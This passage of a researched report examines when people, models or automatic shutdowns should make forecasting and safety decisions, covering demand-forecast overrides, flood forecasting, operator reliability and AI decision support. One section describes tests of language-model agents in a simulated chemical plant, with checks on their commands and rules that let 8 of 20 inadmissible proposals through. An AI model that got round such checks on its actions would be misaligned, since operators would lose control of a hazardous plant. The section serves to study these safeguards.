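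Forecasters' motives also affect their forecasts. In a survey that Fahimnia and colleagues cite, 63.9 percent of forecasters thought that forecasting too low costs more than forecasting too high. Companies often set a service-level target, such as having enough stock in 98.5 percent of periods. That target should affect how much stock the company orders, not its estimate of demand, but forecasters raise their estimates because of it even when researchers tell them to ignore it. Fahimnia and colleagues tested this on 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, and found that a high target raised forecasts further during sales promotions. If the ordering system then adds safety stock, the company buys extra stock twice to guard against the same shortage.

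Planners probably cut a forecast only when they have a specific reason, such as the loss of a large customer, because a cut usually goes against what the sales team hopes for. Cuts may also look more accurate than they are, because a lower forecast leads to less stock, which limits sales.

Overrides that lower a forecast do badly when planners make them for the wrong reasons. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of a car-parts retailer whose model recommends which parts each store should stock. Managers overrode 48 percent of its recommendations in one product category. Overrides that were probably mistaken made up 38 percent of all decisions, so only about a fifth of the overrides were right. When managers overrode the model, they reduced the stock 7 percent of the time for company-owned stores and 37 percent of the time for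 independent stores. Managers said that the independent stores' owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. The cuts for these stores often left out parts that would probably have sold.

### Time horizons and new products

Most field studies observe only the overrides that planners chose to make. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) instead reports a 50-week experiment that randomly assigned 1,888 consumer products to three levels of human involvement. A multinational supplier sold the products through one of China's largest online retailers. A neural network and a statistical model produced the forecasts in six steps. Fifteen experienced forecasters could intervene in none of the steps for some products, two for others, and all six for the rest. The table gives the forecast error as a multiple of actual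 demand, so lower is better.

| Human involvement | New products, 2 weeks ahead | New products, 13 weeks ahead | Established products, 2 weeks ahead | Established products, 13 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| Two steps | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 1.35 |
| All six steps | 1.99 | 2.23 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

With full involvement, the forecasters halved the long-range error for established products but more than doubled the error for products launched in the previous six months. Revilla and colleagues conclude that people improve forecasts most when uncertainty is low and the horizon is long. They suggest that people forecasting two weeks ahead mistake noise for a signal, while those forecasting 13 weeks ahead pay more attention to the long-run average and can use what they know about a product's life cycle.

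One reason for caution is that all the figures are for the last of the 50 weeks, in April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting trade. Another is that the paper doesn't make clear whether its 13-week measure is an error or a ratio of forecast to actual demand, where 1 would be perfect. Either way, full involvement was the worst option for new products and the best for established ones.

The car-parts studies had the opposite result for new products. FM magazine reports that managers' overrides were more valuable for new parts and for parts with volatile demand, and Kesavan and colleagues found the largest gains in accuracy on products whose sales were still growing. This may be because the Chinese retailer sent the supplier its own demand signals and promotion plans, which went straight into the model, so the forecasters had little to add about a new product except guesses. A merchant who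 deals with car parts may know which repairs are becoming more common before the sales data show it. If so, the age of a product matters less than whether the person has information that isn't in the model.

### How profit can rise without better accuracy

Companies care about profit more than accuracy, and a less accurate forecast can be more profitable. Suppose a shop loses $9 for every unit it runs short and $1 for every unit left over, and customers want 100 units. A model that forecasts 90 has an error of 10 and costs the shop $90. A planner who raises the forecast to 120 doubles the error to 20 but reduces the cost to $20. Forecasting accurately and then ordering extra stock would be tidier. Profit can also rise if planners improve forecasts for a few valuable products while worsening them for many cheap ones.

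*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* tested the effect of overrides in the spare-parts experiment. Merchants could change the demand forecasts that an inventory algorithm used for some products but not for others. The overrides raised profit by 4.92 percent on average.

Kesavan and colleagues' experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. In the web appendix, they rank the products by the previous year's profit and divide them into tenths. The top two tenths accounted for 97 percent of the total gain from overrides, while overrides reduced profit in three of the lower tenths. Merchants changed the forecasts of about four in five established products, so they spent much of their time on changes that added little or no profit.

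In this experiment, the overrides also improved accuracy overall. Merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance of the forecast errors but removed 4,130 by offsetting existing errors, a net reduction of 1,768. If every change had been an eighth smaller, the reduction would have been 1,806, so the changes were close to the best size on average. For established products as a group, squared error barely changed (2.26 without overrides and 2.25 with them), although profit rose on the high-margin ones. Overrides also raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, but did not significantly change accuracy for either.

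An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers had the opposite result. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, merchants at a car-parts retailer could override the decisions of a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profit by 5.77 percent overall, raising it on growing products but lowering it on mature and declining ones. In the later experiment, merchants changed an input and the algorithm then calculated the stock, which may have limited the damage from a bad guess. That would fit the argument for overriding assumptions rather than outputs, but the experiments may have differed in other ways.

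### Working forecasters and machine learning on rivers

Studies of river flood forecasting are the closest that field research on overrides comes to a safety decision, because people can drown if forecasters miss a flood. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service's river forecast centres run a physics-based model of each river and adjust it as rain and gauge readings arrive.

Tran, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting*, compared machine-learning models with the official forecasts of the California Nevada River Forecast Center. According to Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the comparison covered 50 locations from 2012 to 2022, with forecasts from 1 to 96 hours ahead. The centre's forecasts were better for both general river flow and flood alerts. Tran and colleagues call this advantage consistent, though Eos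 reports that the machine-learning models could do better at very short lead times before their accuracy quickly declined.

In *Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting*, a University of Minnesota study, McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared a neural network's forecasts with official National Weather Service forecasts. The forecasters were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours, and the network was significantly better after that.

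The weather data probably explain part of the difference. In California and Nevada, the machine-learning models used the weather that actually occurred, while the forecasters used biased weather forecasts. This should have helped the models more at longer lead times, when weather forecasts are less reliable, but the forecasters still did better, so poor weather data can't explain the models' worse results. If the Minnesota network also used the weather that occurred, some of its advantage after 18 hours would disappear in real use.

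The design of the models may matter too. The Minnesota network first uses observed rain, temperature and river flow to estimate the current state of the catchment, the area that drains into the river. It then predicts the flow from that state. When new readings arrive, it updates its estimate, much as a forecaster adjusts a physics-based model during a storm. A model that relies more directly on the latest gauge reading would be accurate for the next hour or two and then become less so, which is the pattern Eos describes.

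Dams control many of California's rivers, and a forecaster who knows about a planned release has a broken-leg cue that rain and past flow do not provide. A forecaster would have less private information of this kind on a river without dams.

The choice of score can also change the ranking. Suppose a river floods at 5 metres and peaks at 5.1. A forecast of 4.9 metres is off by 0.2 but misses the flood, while a forecast of 5.8 is off by 0.7 but correctly warns of it. A network could therefore have a smaller average error and still be a worse guide for an evacuation. Tran and colleagues tested flood alerts separately, and the forecasters did better on those too, so their result is more relevant to safety than a comparison of average flow alone.

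Neither study shows how much the forecasters' overrides contributed. The forecasters worked with a physics-based model, so their results reflect the model, its local calibration and their judgment together. To isolate the effect of the overrides, researchers would have to score the model's forecasts before and after the forecasters changed them. Tran and colleagues call human expertise irreplaceable. Their view has some indirect support, because the centre's forecasts stayed reliable even when the rain forecasts were wrong, but this can't show what the same forecasters would achieve with a good neural network.

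Physics-based and data-driven models can also correct each other's errors without a forecaster stepping in. AGU's *AI boosts National Weather Model flood prediction accuracy sixfold* describes earlier work by two of the same researchers, who combined AI with the National Water Model, a physics-based model of US rivers. Used alone, Google's AI flood model generally predicted too little water in floods. It leaves out details such as elevation, vegetation and reservoirs, which the national model includes. Combining the two kinds of model might therefore remove some of the errors that forecasters now correct by hand.

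### When does a combination beat the better of the two?

The flood studies compare a person using one model with a different model working alone. Laboratory experiments can test the person alone, the AI alone and the person using the AI on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments from fields including medicine and business. It measured each difference in standard deviations to make results on different scales comparable.

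People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better.

Two of the experiments show the contrast well, because the set-up and the AI's accuracy were the same in both.

| Task | AI alone (percent correct) | Person alone (percent correct) | Person with AI (percent correct) |
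|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73 | 55 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 73 | 81 | 90 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, the AI gave its answer and the person made the final decision, as in most forecast overrides.

A little arithmetic shows how selective an override has to be. Suppose the AI is right with probability $p$, people correct a share $r$ of its errors, and they spoil a share $s$ of its right answers. The combination is more accurate than the AI alone only if

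$$(1-p)\,r>p\,s.$$

If people correct half of the errors of an AI that is right 73 percent of the time, they can spoil up to 18 percent of its right answers without lowering overall accuracy. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, they can spoil only 2.6 percent. As models improve, people have to intervene less often and with better reasons. These limits change when some errors do more harm than others. If a missed flood does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, a forecaster who catches one extra flood but issues ten extra false alarms still reduces the total harm.

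A newer analysis found much the same pattern for generative AI, such as chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse the studies, with small checks by the researchers. In 171 comparisons, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The analysis excluded simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about demand or flood forecasting in particular.

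Both analyses compare the human-model combination with whichever of the two did better alone, but in operations nobody knows in advance which that will be, and it can change. A load model may be better than its users in an ordinary March and worse in the first week of a lockdown. An average over one fixed set of tasks does not measure the value of having someone who can take over when the model drifts.

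Dividing the work in advance may do better than letting people second-guess every output. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled separate parts of a task, although the analysis could not establish that the division was the cause. The earlier analysis included only three experiments with a fixed division, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance. The Minnesota results suggest that, for rivers, forecasters could handle the first 12 to 18 hours and the network the later hours. Neither flood study tested this division, and the California results suggest that the right division would have to be worked out for each river.

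### Ways to limit harmful overrides

The simplest remedy is to correct for people's known biases after they adjust a forecast. Fildes and colleagues improved planners' adjusted forecasts this way. In a basic version, a company would scale new increases by how past ones turned out. If sales had risen on average by only half as much as planners expected, and a planner now raised a forecast from 100 to 140, the company would use 120. This keeps the planner's information about the direction of the change and removes the usual exaggeration. It works only while the bias is stable, and planners who learn that the company halves their increases may start to double them.

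*Light-touch forecasting* proposes a method that uses planners' judgment where it is reliable, such as on the direction of a change, and otherwise involves them as little as possible. Its accuracy was similar to that of more traditional methods, so the main benefit is saving time. In an online experiment, people spent 38 percent less time on planning than with the usual way of adjusting forecasts. In the spare-parts experiment, limiting overrides to the most profitable fifth of products would have kept nearly all of the extra profit and spared the merchants most of the work.

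Companies can also require planners to show how they reached a number. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes a manufacturing study in which forecasters had to break their demand forecasts down into specific sources of demand. This reduced forecast errors and some employees' excessive optimism, which is harder to hide in an itemized forecast than in a single total.

River forecasters could record their reasoning in a similar way. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to turn forecasters' expertise into explicit steps. It compares a new storm with similar past floods, estimates plausible ranges for the peak and total volume of water, and uses these ranges to choose settings for a physics-based model. Forecasters review the result before anyone issues a warning. In tests on the South Yamhill River, the observed peaks and volumes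 fell within the estimated ranges, and the system improved simulations of several floods. The tests covered only one basin and did not compare the system with forecasters working in their usual way.

Correcting bias requires more care with flood forecasts than with grocery forecasts. A centre makes thousands of routine forecasts but sees few extreme floods, so it has little evidence of how its forecasters err when the danger is greatest. Forecasters may also deliberately predict a higher river level than they expect, because a missed flood is worse than a false alarm, and an automatic correction would remove that safety margin. The centre would do better to ask forecasters for a best estimate and a separate margin, and correct only the estimate.

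## How well do plant operators handle safety decisions, with and without AI?

A plant operator facing a runaway reaction may have only a few minutes to act and may never have seen one before, whereas river forecasters usually have hours to revise a forecast and see how it turned out within days. The case for letting the operator decide depends on the operator being well informed, which a plant can mostly check before anything goes wrong.

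### What does it take to be well informed?

An operator is well informed about a safety decision if five conditions hold:

- The relevant instruments work, and they cover the range the process could reach.
- The operator knows how the process responds to each available action.
- Some evidence comes from outside the main instruments or model, such as a second gauge.
- The operator has practised similar decisions and quickly learned whether they were right.
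- The operator has enough time to notice the problem, diagnose it and act.

The condition about practice comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by two psychologists who began with opposing views. Daniel Kahneman had studied experts' errors, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the situation offers regular cues to what will happen next and the expert has long practiced reading those cues with rapid, clear feedback. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound.

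Chemical plants offer regular cues, because the physics doesn't change from day to day. Operators get plenty of feedback on ordinary control, since temperatures respond within minutes when they adjust a valve, but very little on accidents. Suppose cooling fails once in ten years, as in the earlier example, and an operator is on shift a fifth of the time. Over a 30-year career she can expect 0.6 cooling failures and has about a 55 percent chance of never facing one, so she can be an expert at running the plant with little or no experience of handling an emergency.

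Simulators give operators some of the practice they otherwise lack. They work well for faults that engineers already understand, such as a failed pump. But a simulator responds the way its designers think the plant would, so it can give trainees fast, clear feedback that is wrong.

### The ironies of automation

Automation makes the lack of practice worse. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a plant partly because they consider operators unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that designers could not automate. They also expect operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Operators are therefore often left with the hardest cases.

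Meanwhile, the operators lose what they need to handle those cases. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be out of practice when she has to take control. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people retain it by using it and seeing the results. Operators also need time to understand the plant's current state. Bainbridge described operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in the middle of an emergency doesn't have that time.

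People are also bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An automatic controller can hide a developing fault too. If a cooling pipe slowly blocks, the controller opens the valve further, which keeps the temperature normal until the valve is fully open. By the time the operator sees a problem, much of the safety margin is gone.

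Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She noted that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar events alongside set responses.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (2007), in *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, traced it to the restart of a tower that separates hydrocarbons. Operators pumped liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The liquid eventually overflowed into a vent system, escaped and caught fire.

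The control room operator had poor information about how full the tower was. The level gauge covered only the bottom few feet of the 170-foot tower. Shortly before the release, it showed about 8 feet and falling, when the liquid was at about 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound, and the glass for checking the level by eye was unreadable. The mismatch between the flows into and out of the tower was the best independent evidence available, but the two flows appeared on different screens, so nothing drew attention to it.

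In most of the 19 previous startups that the investigators examined, operators had filled the tower beyond the gauge's range without a disaster, so they had wrongly learned that this was safe. BP had cut the refinery's training staff from 28 to eight, and operators had no simulator for practicing startups. The control-room operator had also worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. He had hours to act but no sign that anything was wrong.

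A very simple causal model that compared the flow in with the flow out would have shown the tower filling, and an operator could have checked it with a calculator. A complex model trained on the level gauge would have reproduced the gauge's error.

### How often do operators fail?

Accident statistics are a poor measure of how well operators handle safety decisions. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that attribute 80 percent of accidents in the process industries to human error, and 70 percent in oil and gas. These figures leave out every time an operator prevented an accident, which is the denominator problem Ale and Slater describe. They also depend on what counts as an operator's error. At Texas City, one could as easily blame the gauge, the screens or the shift pattern as the operators.

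Human reliability analysis instead estimates how often people fail at a given task. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann (1983) wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the standard reference. Its basic estimates of how often a nuclear control-room team fails to diagnose a single abnormal event depend almost entirely on how much time the team has.

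| Time available for diagnosis (minutes) | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.0001 |

The operator of the hypothetical vessel described earlier has 7.5 minutes between the alarm and the automatic shutdown. Even if the action itself took no time, her chance of failure would be between 0.1 and 0.2, according to the table. An extra ten minutes of warning would help her far more than a slightly more accurate forecast.

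*The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005) starts from a 0.01 chance of a wrong diagnosis and multiplies it for each bad condition. The multiplier is 10 if time is barely adequate, 10 if the operator has little training or experience, and 50 if the instruments are missing or misleading, which alone would raise the estimated chance of a wrong diagnosis to one in two.

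All these numbers are rough. Swain and Guttmann relied heavily on expert judgement, and for most of the times in the table they allowed for an error of about tenfold in either direction. Researchers have since collected better data, and Gursel and colleagues describe HuREX, a framework that estimates error probabilities from nuclear simulators and real events. Chemical plants are more varied than nuclear ones, so figures from nuclear control rooms are only a rough guide to them.

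### Alarm floods

A serious fault often sets off many alarms at once, because one failed pump can disturb the levels, flows and temperatures around it. Under a common definition, an alarm flood begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Swain and Guttmann estimated the probability that a person fails to respond at all to any particular alarm in a group, which is lower than the probability of failing to respond correctly. Their estimate is 0.0001 for a single alarm, 0.003 for each of five, 0.05 for each of ten, and 0.25 for each when more than 40 sound close together.

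In the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, the two operators received 275 alarms, or about one every 2.3 seconds, according to the official report by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (1997). Nobody could have read the alarms at that rate, let alone found the few that mattered. The control system also showed a shut valve as open.

Process-safety engineers usually assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten. IEC 61511 (2016), the international standard for safety instrumented systems, is consistent with this. It lets engineers claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from protection that runs in the ordinary control system, where most alarms originate. EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide to alarm systems, advises against claiming a failure rate below one in 100 for any operator action, however simple.

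The one-in-ten figure holds only if the alarm is clear, the operator knows what to do and there is time to do it. The estimate of one accident in 10,000 years in the section on causal models is based on this figure. If a flood of alarms raised the operator's failure rate to one in two, the estimate would rise to one accident in 2,000 years.

### AI support in a simulated formaldehyde plant

An AI system could help by identifying the cause of a fault and recommending a response. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 48 volunteers in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and none were working operators. Twenty-three had on-screen procedures, and the other 25 had the same procedures plus the AI system.

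The system's core is an influence diagram, which is a causal Bayesian network with possible actions and their costs added. The researchers built it mainly from the physical equations of the process. It calculates a probability for each possible fault $h$ from the evidence $e$, and then recommends the action $a$ with the highest expected value:

$$EU(a)=\sum_h P(h\mid e)\,U(a,h)$$

Suppose nitrogen stops flowing into a methanol tank. The cause is a faulty controller with probability 0.7 and a failed supply with probability 0.3. Setting the flow by hand costs nothing if the controller is at fault but leads to a loss of 100 if the supply has failed. Switching to the backup supply costs 10 either way. The expected values are −30 and −10, so the diagram recommends the backup even though a faulty controller is more likely. (These numbers are illustrative.)

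The diagram gives a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A neural network trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) then calculates an exact value, such as 5.6. If that value falls outside the diagram's range, the operator sees only the range. A readable causal model thus sets limits on an opaque one, which is sensible where a bad number could be dangerous.

Participants faced three fault scenarios. In one, the methanol tank's pressure control failed. In another, the tank's nitrogen supply failed, and the backup took two minutes to start. In either case, air can enter the tank and form a flammable mixture if the pressure drops too far. In the last and hardest scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague made repairs on site.

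| Average time (seconds) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control: first action | 276 | 107 |
| Pressure control: setting the correct flow | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply: first action | 267 | 63 |
| Nitrogen supply: switching to the backup | 361 | 155 |
| Cooling fault: first action | 190 | 117 |

The differences in first action for the two tank faults were statistically significant, as was the faster switch to the backup. Saving more than three minutes is a large benefit when an operator has only seven and a half. The other two differences could be due to chance.

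*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be the same trial with two more groups, 92 people in all. Both added groups used paper procedures, one with unsorted alarms and the other with alarms ranked by importance. In the alarm flood, when people most needed help, the error rate was lower with ranked alarms, but adding AI support to ranked alarms and on-screen procedures brought no clear gain. The evidence for ranking is weak, because the researchers ran 31 tests on that comparison, and one or two would produce a result like this (p = 0.034) by chance.

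The AI may even have done harm there. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report a response time for the cooling fault of 788 seconds without AI and 680 with it, and treat the lower figure as better. But Amazu and colleagues define response time as how long participants kept the reactor under control, so lower would be worse. The difference was not significant. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) found that participants with AI set the controls less accurately during the flood and felt a heavier workload.

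Faster action did not clearly lead to fewer failures. AI support had no significant effect on the error rate in any of the three scenarios, but it made the consequences less serious when the nitrogen supply failed.

### Did people understand the plant less well?

When researchers questioned participants during a scenario, those with AI support scored lower on awareness of the plant. They did worse on questions about monitoring and intervention, while the difference on planning was not significant. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who worked through the standard procedures were slower but understood the situation better. The lower awareness with AI support is close to what Bainbridge predicted, and it appeared within a single session.

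The awareness result is uncertain. A questionnaire that participants filled in afterwards showed no difference. Abbas and colleagues found that people who received more alarms tended to score higher on the awareness measure, and participants with AI had fewer alarms, which may explain part of the gap. The papers' summaries are also unreliable. Abbas and colleagues say in their abstract that awareness rose, but their results show that it fell. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report a lower workload, but only frustration fell significantly, not the overall workload score.

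Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using such a system when time is short and the standard procedures otherwise. That would give operators some practice with the procedures, but the alarm flood suggests that the support may fail when they have been told to rely on it. The trial also can't show whether operators would catch bad advice, because Abbas and colleagues treated the network's suggested values as ideal. The nurses and radiologists described earlier often followed wrong predictions.

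Abbas and colleagues propose monitoring the operator as well as the plant. They trained a statistical model on records of alarms, process readings and participants' actions. It identified who would fail in the alarm flood with 95.8 percent accuracy, often well in advance. Because there were fewer than 50 participants, each wrong prediction changes that figure by about two points. If the model also works on experienced operators in a real plant, its warnings could prompt a supervisor to step in.

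### AI control in working plants

AI already controls parts of some working plants. In March 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR announced that a reinforcement-learning system had run a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days without human control. The column had been hard to automate, and experienced operators had adjusted its valves by hand. The plant adopted the system permanently the following year.

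The system's task was routine control. It had to keep product quality and liquid levels on target while making good use of waste heat, and the plant's safety systems remained in place. Its success is good evidence that AI can take over skilled manual work in a real plant, but almost no evidence about emergencies. Using the system also removes some of the daily practice that operators would draw on in an emergency.

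### Language-model agents and plant faults

Researchers have tested language-model agents on plant faults only in simulation. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. It has eight automatic control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions, six of which stop the plant. When a monitoring program detects a fault, the agent receives relevant facts about the equipment and a list of likely causes. It can then issue up to three commands to change targets, reduce production or start a standby pump, but it can't alter or bypass a safety function.

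The tests covered 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. Vyas and Mercangöz then tried four small language models, all far behind the best available in late 2026, with five ways of checking their commands. The table shows in how many scenarios the plant still stopped.

| Check on the agent's commands | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
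|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, beyond whether the command was valid | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same language model | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The agents prevented more than half of the stops, but the checks made little difference for the three stronger models. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a change from seven stops to five could easily be due to chance. Fixed rules helped the weakest model most. When a single pump failed, it did nothing unless it had the rules, which led it to start the standby pump within two and a half minutes. The rules required it to fill in a structured record for each action, which may have prompted it to act.

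Checks seemed to matter more when an agent could intervene repeatedly. In a separate set of runs, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault lasted. The plant stopped in nine scenarios without checks, 11 when the same model reviewed the decisions, and five with either simulation or fixed rules.

Some of the agents' mistakes came from misjudging cause and effect. In one scenario, a drum that collects liquid from the column was leaking. An unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, which made the controller draw off even more liquid. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 if the agent had done nothing. The simulation check prevented this error because it predicted the action's effect on the drum. Giving the models more information about the process did not reliably prevent such errors.

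### What the agent tests leave out

A plant stop in these tests usually means that a safety function worked, and is not an accident. In four scenarios with a failed condenser, none of the single actions that the researchers evaluated could have kept the plant within safe limits. A controlled shutdown may be the right response there, but the main score counts it as a failure. The researchers' other measure is money. They charge $20,000 for each stop, and these charges make up about 90 percent of the $399,000 gap between the plant with no agent and a plant with no faults. The results therefore concern lost production in a safety setting, and they don't show that agents would prevent injuries.

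The simulation also paused while the agents chose their actions. When the reflux pump, which returns liquid to the top of the column, failed and nobody responded, the plant stopped 6.9 minutes later. Mistral 7B with the simulation check took an average of 6.75 minutes per decision on the researchers' hardware, so in a running plant its answer would have come at about the time the plant shut down. GPT-5 nano with fixed rules took 28 seconds. The simulation check also used an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its faults, an advantage that no real plant could offer.

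The fixed rules also failed to catch some inadmissible proposals. In a separate test, they blocked 12 of 20 proposals designed to be inadmissible. The plant's own safety functions would still have been in force, but only because they are independent of the agent.

Vyas and Mercangöz did not test human operators on the same 20 scenarios, so nobody knows whether the agents did better or worse than a trained person would. They also did not compare the agents with a simple automatic rule. Much of the agents' success came from starting a standby pump after the main one failed, which many plants already do automatically without AI.

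## Who should make a safety decision: the operator, a model or an automatic shutdown?

An automatic shutdown should make the decision when engineers have foreseen the hazard and it develops too fast for people to respond. When a hazard is slow and unfamiliar, an informed operator should usually decide. Data-driven models and AI agents like those tested in simulated plants can give earlier warning, but few companies could gather enough evidence to trust either to make a safety decision alone.

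### How the three compare

| | Informed operator | Data-driven model | Automatic shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Minutes | Usually seconds or less | Seconds or less |
| Past cases needed | Few, given knowledge of the process | Many, including real hazards | None, but engineers must have foreseen the hazard |
| Independent information | A second gauge, a colleague on site | Nothing beyond its inputs | Its own sensors |
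| Reversibility | Can start with small steps and undo them | Depends on what its designers allow | One fixed action, usually a full stop |
| False alarms | Can check before acting | Often frequent when hazards are rare | Rare if the limit is well above normal operation |

When a large steam turbine suddenly loses its electrical load, it can reach a destructive speed within seconds. No operator could notice, diagnose and act in that time, so an automatic trip closes the steam valves when the turbine reaches a fixed speed. A model could act just as fast, but engineers can check a fixed limit completely because it is a single number, and a technician can test it by feeding in a false speed reading.

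Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation says in its *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014) that protection should start automatically for faults that develop in less than about half an hour.

A fixed limit protects only against hazards that its designers foresaw. In February 2017, during heavy rain, a hole opened in the main spillway of Oroville Dam in California. Managers could keep sending water down the damaged spillway or let the lake rise over an emergency spillway that had not carried water since the dam opened in 1968. There were no past overflows to train a model on, but the managers had days to inspect the site and consult experts.

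The dam's managers restricted the main spillway, and the lake overflowed. The ground below the emergency spillway eroded much faster than they expected, so the authorities told about 188,000 people to leave. The managers then released more water down the main spillway, which lowered the lake, and the dam held. Independent investigators reported in 2018 that the managers had allowed the overflow against the advice of engineers and geologists who knew the rock was poor. Events moved slowly enough for people to correct a bad decision, but better-informed people would probably not have made it.

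A shutdown is a cautious choice only if it leaves the system safe. Stopping a reactor usually does, but cutting off electricity can be dangerous. During a winter storm in February 2021, ERCOT's operators ordered power cuts as the Texas grid's frequency fell. The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes below that level, more generators would have disconnected automatically, probably blacking out the whole grid. The cuts prevented that but left millions of people without power in freezing weather. Texas health officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them to cold. The operators had to choose between two harms, and no fixed action would suit every such case.

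### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

Suppose a shutdown costs $200,000 in lost production and would prevent an accident costing $100 million, including a value for deaths and injuries. If the probability of the accident is $p$, doing nothing costs $p$ times $100 million on average. The shutdown is therefore cheaper when

$$p>\frac{200{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000}=0.002,$$

or 0.2 percent. At that threshold, 499 of every 500 shutdowns are unnecessary, but they are still worthwhile, because 500 shutdowns cost the same as one accident. A company that reprimands operators for unnecessary stops is in effect telling them to wait until the risk is much higher.

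The calculation assumes that the shutdown always works and creates no danger of its own. If it prevents the accident only 80 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 0.25 percent. Restarting a plant is also risky, as the Texas City explosion showed. If each restart had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a similar accident, that would add $10,000 to the cost of a shutdown and raise the threshold to 0.21 percent.

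Such a threshold is hard to apply in the moment. An operator can't tell a risk of 0.1 percent from one of 0.4 percent by looking at a screen, and none of the four pretrained load models described earlier gives quantiles extreme enough to represent either risk. But engineers can estimate in advance the temperature at which the risk passes 0.2 percent and set the automatic limit there or lower.

Even with a low threshold for shutting down, false alarms can cost more than the accidents they prevent. Suppose a model checks a plant every hour and wrongly shuts it down in 0.1 percent of those hours. That would cause about nine shutdowns a year and cost $1.75 million. The plant in the earlier example has one $100 million accident every 10,000 years on average, which works out to $10,000 a year. The model would therefore cost far more than it saved, even if it prevented every accident. Only about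 one in 88,000 of its alarms would be real, compared with the one in 500 needed to justify a shutdown. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask infrastructure owners to compare a system's false alarms with how often real problems occur.

Hospitals have the same difficulty. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a test of a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18 percent of all hospital patients. If 50 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis, only about one in 11 of the 180 patients flagged would have it. Those odds might easily justify a quick blood test, but staff who see so many false alerts may begin to ignore them.

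### How many cases does it take to trust a model?

If a model fails in a fraction $p$ of cases, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent cases without failing is $(1-p)^n$. Engineers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below $p$ once this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

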